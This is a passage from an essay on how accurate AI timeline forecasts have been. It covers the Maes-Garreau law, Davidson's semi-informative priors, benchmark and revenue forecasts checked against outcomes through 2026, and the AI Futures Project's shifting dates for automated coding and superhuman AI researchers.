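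Kevin Kelly turned her observation into a law in 2007, naming it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, defines the "point" as the latest date a prediction can come true while the forecaster is still alive. Kelly's law was that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point". He gathered predictions of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future unimaginable, and about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100.

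Under Kelly's law, the predicted date falls before the forecaster dies. Maes had reported more specifically that it falls near the end of the forecaster's life, and Armstrong and Sotala tested this version. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22 percent) fell within five years before or after the expected death. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' ages and their predicted waits. If forecasters chose dates near the end of their own lives, the young would predict much longer waits than the old, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

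Neither result refutes Kelly's wording. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who both expect AI in fifteen years fit his law, but their predictions show no correlation with age. A direct count on an early version of the data, which assumed that everyone lives to 80, put 31 of 65 predictions within the forecaster's lifetime, just under half rather than the "most" in his law. Even a clear majority would have been weak evidence of wishful thinking, because a 45-year-old who expects AI in twenty years places it within her lifetime whether she wants it or dreads it.

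Predictions of human-level AI therefore show little sign of the effect. Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the effect should be stronger for technologies that could directly save the forecaster from death, such as copying a mind, than for human-level AI, which by itself would not.

### Always twenty years away

A sensible forecaster could, in principle, go on saying indefinitely that AI is twenty years away, though sceptics often treat decades of such forecasts as damning. Suppose that human-level AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any year, however long people have waited. The chance of twenty years without it is 0.966²⁰, or about one half, so the median wait is twenty years. If it has not arrived by then, the median remaining wait is still twenty years, just as an old radioactive atom is no closer to decaying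 than a new one.

Suppose that three such forecasts fail in a row, over sixty years. If the forecasters had the odds right, the chance of this is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. If the true median wait was forty years, each twenty-year forecast has about a 0.71 chance of failing, and the chance that all three fail is about 0.35. Three misses are therefore about 2.8 times as likely if the forecasters were too optimistic by a factor of two.

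Three misses are modest evidence of bias. Someone who initially thought bias and no bias equally likely should now give bias a probability of about 74 percent, and someone who started at 20 percent should move to about 41 percent. Even the theory that human-level AI will never arrive, which guarantees three misses, becomes only eight times more likely relative to the original forecast. These figures assume that the misses are independent, so they should come from separate periods.

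The predicted wait for AGI has also changed over time. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about fifty years to about seven. Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do, but the wait would not have shrunk if forecasters had always said "twenty years".

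### Counting years without success

The illustration assumed that people know the yearly chance of human-level AI, but in practice nobody does. Every year without human-level AI is some reason to think the chance is lower. Davidson (2021) worked out how much lower in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost, and treated each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as a failed attempt to build it.

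The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. After 64 failed years that is 1/66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 comes to 20 percent. Davidson rejected this figure, because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten. His replacement lets the forecaster choose a more believable starting point:

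chance next year = 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success in the first year, *n* is the number of failed years, and *v* sets how firmly the forecaster holds to her starting estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which she starts at 1/100 and sees 100 failed years. Her estimate drops to 1/200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 if *v* is 10.

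For his central estimate, Davidson chose a first-year chance of 1/300, with *v* at 1. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, because that many failures are unsurprising when the chance of success is so small. The chance of success within a sixteen-year period falls from about 5 percent at the start to about 4 percent for the years up to 2036. Davidson then allowed for rapid growth in the number of AI researchers and in computing power, which means more attempts each year. He also gave some weight to AGI being impossible. His final estimate was 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

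The chance assigned to the first year affects the result far more than the failures do, and it is the hardest part to defend. To estimate it, Davidson looked at how long scientific fields have taken to reach ambitious goals, how seldom a technology transforms work and society, and how long notable mathematical conjectures have stayed open. He considered all these comparisons weak and favoured a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100. He also admitted that assuming a constant chance is unrealistic, although models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence gave results within a factor of two of the constant-chance model's after a few decades.

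In a shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to rule out a probability above 15 percent of AGI by 2036, but does not justify one below 5 percent. To go lower, a sceptic must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or must have other evidence, such as how far current systems fall short.

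The formula does give sceptics a better version of the "always twenty years away" complaint. Suppose a forecaster starts with a median wait of twenty years (*N* = 21, *v* = 1) and afterwards learns only that AI has not arrived. After twenty years her median wait should be forty years, and after sixty it should be eighty. If she still says "twenty years" by then, she needs a reason other than the passage of time, which could be progress in the technology. Davidson deliberately excluded that kind of evidence and offered his 8 percent as a starting point for people to adjust after looking at what AI systems could do.

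## Have forecasts made since 2016 been too early or too late?

It is too early to check forecasts that put human-level AI in the 2030s. But forecasters since 2016 have also predicted when smaller events would happen, such as AI reaching a given score on a test, and many of those dates have passed. Most forecasts of test scores were too low. Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have been mixed. They expected driverless cars and public concern too early, and they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

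### From 2016 to 2022

In a 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated the year by which each milestone on a list had a 50% chance of being reached. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares those estimates with events up to 2023. By then, the researchers had missed about equally in both directions. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, and one arrived that year. They expected a program that could explain its moves in a computer game in 2026, and one arrived four years earlier. Good median forecasts should miss about equally in both directions, so this survey gives no reason to make forecasts earlier or later.

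Later forecasts tended to underestimate AI test scores. In a 2021 contest, superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments) expected the best AI score on a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU to rise from 44 to 57 percent by June 2022. It reached 68 percent. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in a Metaculus tournament also underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the research literature.

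*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a larger exercise, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) reported that they were all wrong.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

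Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so they were unusually bullish.

| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
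| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, though the jump on FrontierMath was easier to foresee than it looks from the table. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24 percent, and the organizers updated their reference figures a few weeks after the survey opened. The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where some people had not extrapolated the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking.

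Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. A person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades if they think the benchmarks measure little of what human-level AI requires. Accurate forecasts of test scores therefore don't show who is right about human-level AI.

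The same people's forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. The more optimistic respondents tripled that figure, and tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, still gives only $19.2 billion. But they overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

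### Who was furthest out?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the next, larger set of forecasts, which covered the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd included his own forecasts. He runs a newsletter on AI and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

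| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
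| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most of the panel he forecast with, so the typical panellist's forecasts of the two test scores were further off than his. He had not expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath until 2030.

The most striking failure was the mathematics forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years before the researchers' median date, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of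 the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also misread how scores grow. On the curve he describes, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, because both double the score. Someone who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points will guess far too low.

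Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, made a similar compromise between trends. In January she forecast the time horizon that AI models would reach on software tasks by the end of 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, defines this as the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24 to allow for a faster trend. By early March METR had estimated a newer model's horizon at about twelve hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative, though the new estimate was very rough, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

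Both forecasters adjusted a first guess towards a longer record, roughly as Kahneman and Tversky recommended. In this case the adjustment made their forecasts less accurate, because the recent trend was a better predictor.

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to eighteen. By that rule the delay is at most a year, but events can take three times as long as predicted, compared with about 1.6 times for the thesis students' best guesses. If the threefold ratio held over longer periods, an event forecast for five years away could arrive ten years late, but an 18-month record doesn't show that it would.

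Company leaders' best-known predictions look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, four of them misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90 percent of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce that year. Its compilers pick the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. A more important prediction, which Anthropic made in March 2025, is due soon. The company wrote that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt that date.

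### Planners and observers again

Todd's ranking resembles the experiment in which students expected to finish their own assignment earlier than they did, and observers expected them to finish later than they did. Company leaders are like the students because they are doing the work, while superforecasters and the public are like the observers. If the same bias affects AI forecasts, a sceptic should move the leaders' dates later and the observers' dates earlier.

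This reading is an inference, because nobody designed these forecasts to test it, and some of the evidence fits it badly. The surveyed AI researchers work in the field, yet their forecasts for mathematics were still decades too late, perhaps because most of them were not forecasting their own projects. Leaders also differ from observers in other ways. They see models before the public does, which should make them more accurate, and they may name early dates to attract investors. A better test would ask laboratory staff privately when they expect their own next model and a rival's.

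Todd's record is also limited evidence about AI timelines. It covers 18 months, consists mostly of benchmarks and revenue, and doesn't include human-level AI. Many of the misses share one cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are no more independent than the founders' misses were. If the trend slows in 2027, the same forecasters' predictions could all turn out too early.

### A forecast that slipped and came back

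The AI Futures Project has published enough revisions for outsiders to see its forecasts move both earlier and later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put more than half of her probability on the years after it. Several newspapers later compared 2027 with the group's newer medians, which made the change in its forecasts look bigger than it was.

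The forecasts concern three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

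| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | about 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

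The dates up to August are medians. They slipped in 2025 partly because the group changed its reasoning. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it moved full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing new data that showed faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because a new model had impressed him, a judgement that could as easily have led him to raise it.

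By August the group preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, set out, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That implies a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until May 2028. The date depends heavily on the current uplift, which people dispute. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029. Lifland's overall forecast gave the Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070.

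The largest change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that speedup by November. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected advanced AI soonest among them, had given a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all of them expected one in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

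They published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and could not say with confidence why their earlier model had failed. METR's report was the biggest influence on the new dates, so an error in it would affect all of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent. He worried that some people were overreacting, since small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates.

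This history doesn't fit the complaint that the predicted date always recedes, but *AI 2027* was still too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate the group later raised to between 70 and 90 percent. Most other observers were too late, and this difference is further evidence that the whole record can't be explained by whether forecasters were building AI or observing it.

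The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group made this explicit only in August, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the group had been unclear about it before, so the older and newer dates are not strictly comparable. Such slowdowns have begun on a small scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

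If AI misses a forecast date because governments halt development, the forecasters will not have misjudged how long the work takes. But a forecaster could use any pause as an excuse, so it matters whether the pause was long enough to explain the miss. A six-week pause, for example, cannot account for a two-year miss.

### Slower on the road and in the office

Driverless cars are the sceptics' best case, because so many people inside and outside the industry expected them too soon. Rodney Brooks, an early doubter, published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has graded them regularly since. In many of them, he named a year before which something would not happen. He predicted that a driverless taxi service able to pick up and drop off passengers at any location, even within only a limited part of a major American city, would not arrive before 2032.

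Brooks was right that hopes for driverless taxis by 2020 were years too early, but his own date now looks too late. Waymo's service in San Francisco may already meet his description, depending on how strictly one reads "anywhere". People who took the delay to mean that driverless taxis were not coming were also wrong.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checked forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete against OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100 for both companies, and Naam found that the gap was growing. This is a serious problem for anyone who converts a test result directly into a date for automating research. The forecasts of test scores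 could still be right, because messy work inside a company is harder than a task with a clear goal and quick feedback.

AI has also not yet had a large effect on employment or economic output, as Todd and most of the forecasters he scored expected. *AI 2027* was too early about public concern and about a Chinese government drive to consolidate its AI projects. It was too late about revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Companies can buy software over the internet as soon as it is useful to them, but Waymo has to build up a fleet and get a licence for it. That may be why AI revenue grew faster than forecast while self-driving cars spread more slowly.

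### Experts who still say 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

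Experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, assuming it happens this century. Multiplying by 0.8, to account for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, gives 20, 40 and 60 percent, so the date with even odds overall falls in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since medians from different people don't combine exactly.

The panel's short-term forecasts were already proving too late. Experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Panellists answered six months before the METR report that led the AI Futures Project to change its dates, and some may have changed their minds since.

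Different definitions do not explain why the two groups disagree. The panel's definition requires AI to be better than nine in ten professionals, which is a lower bar than the AI Futures Project's requirement that AI be at least as good as the top experts. Yet the panel's median forecast is more than twenty years later.
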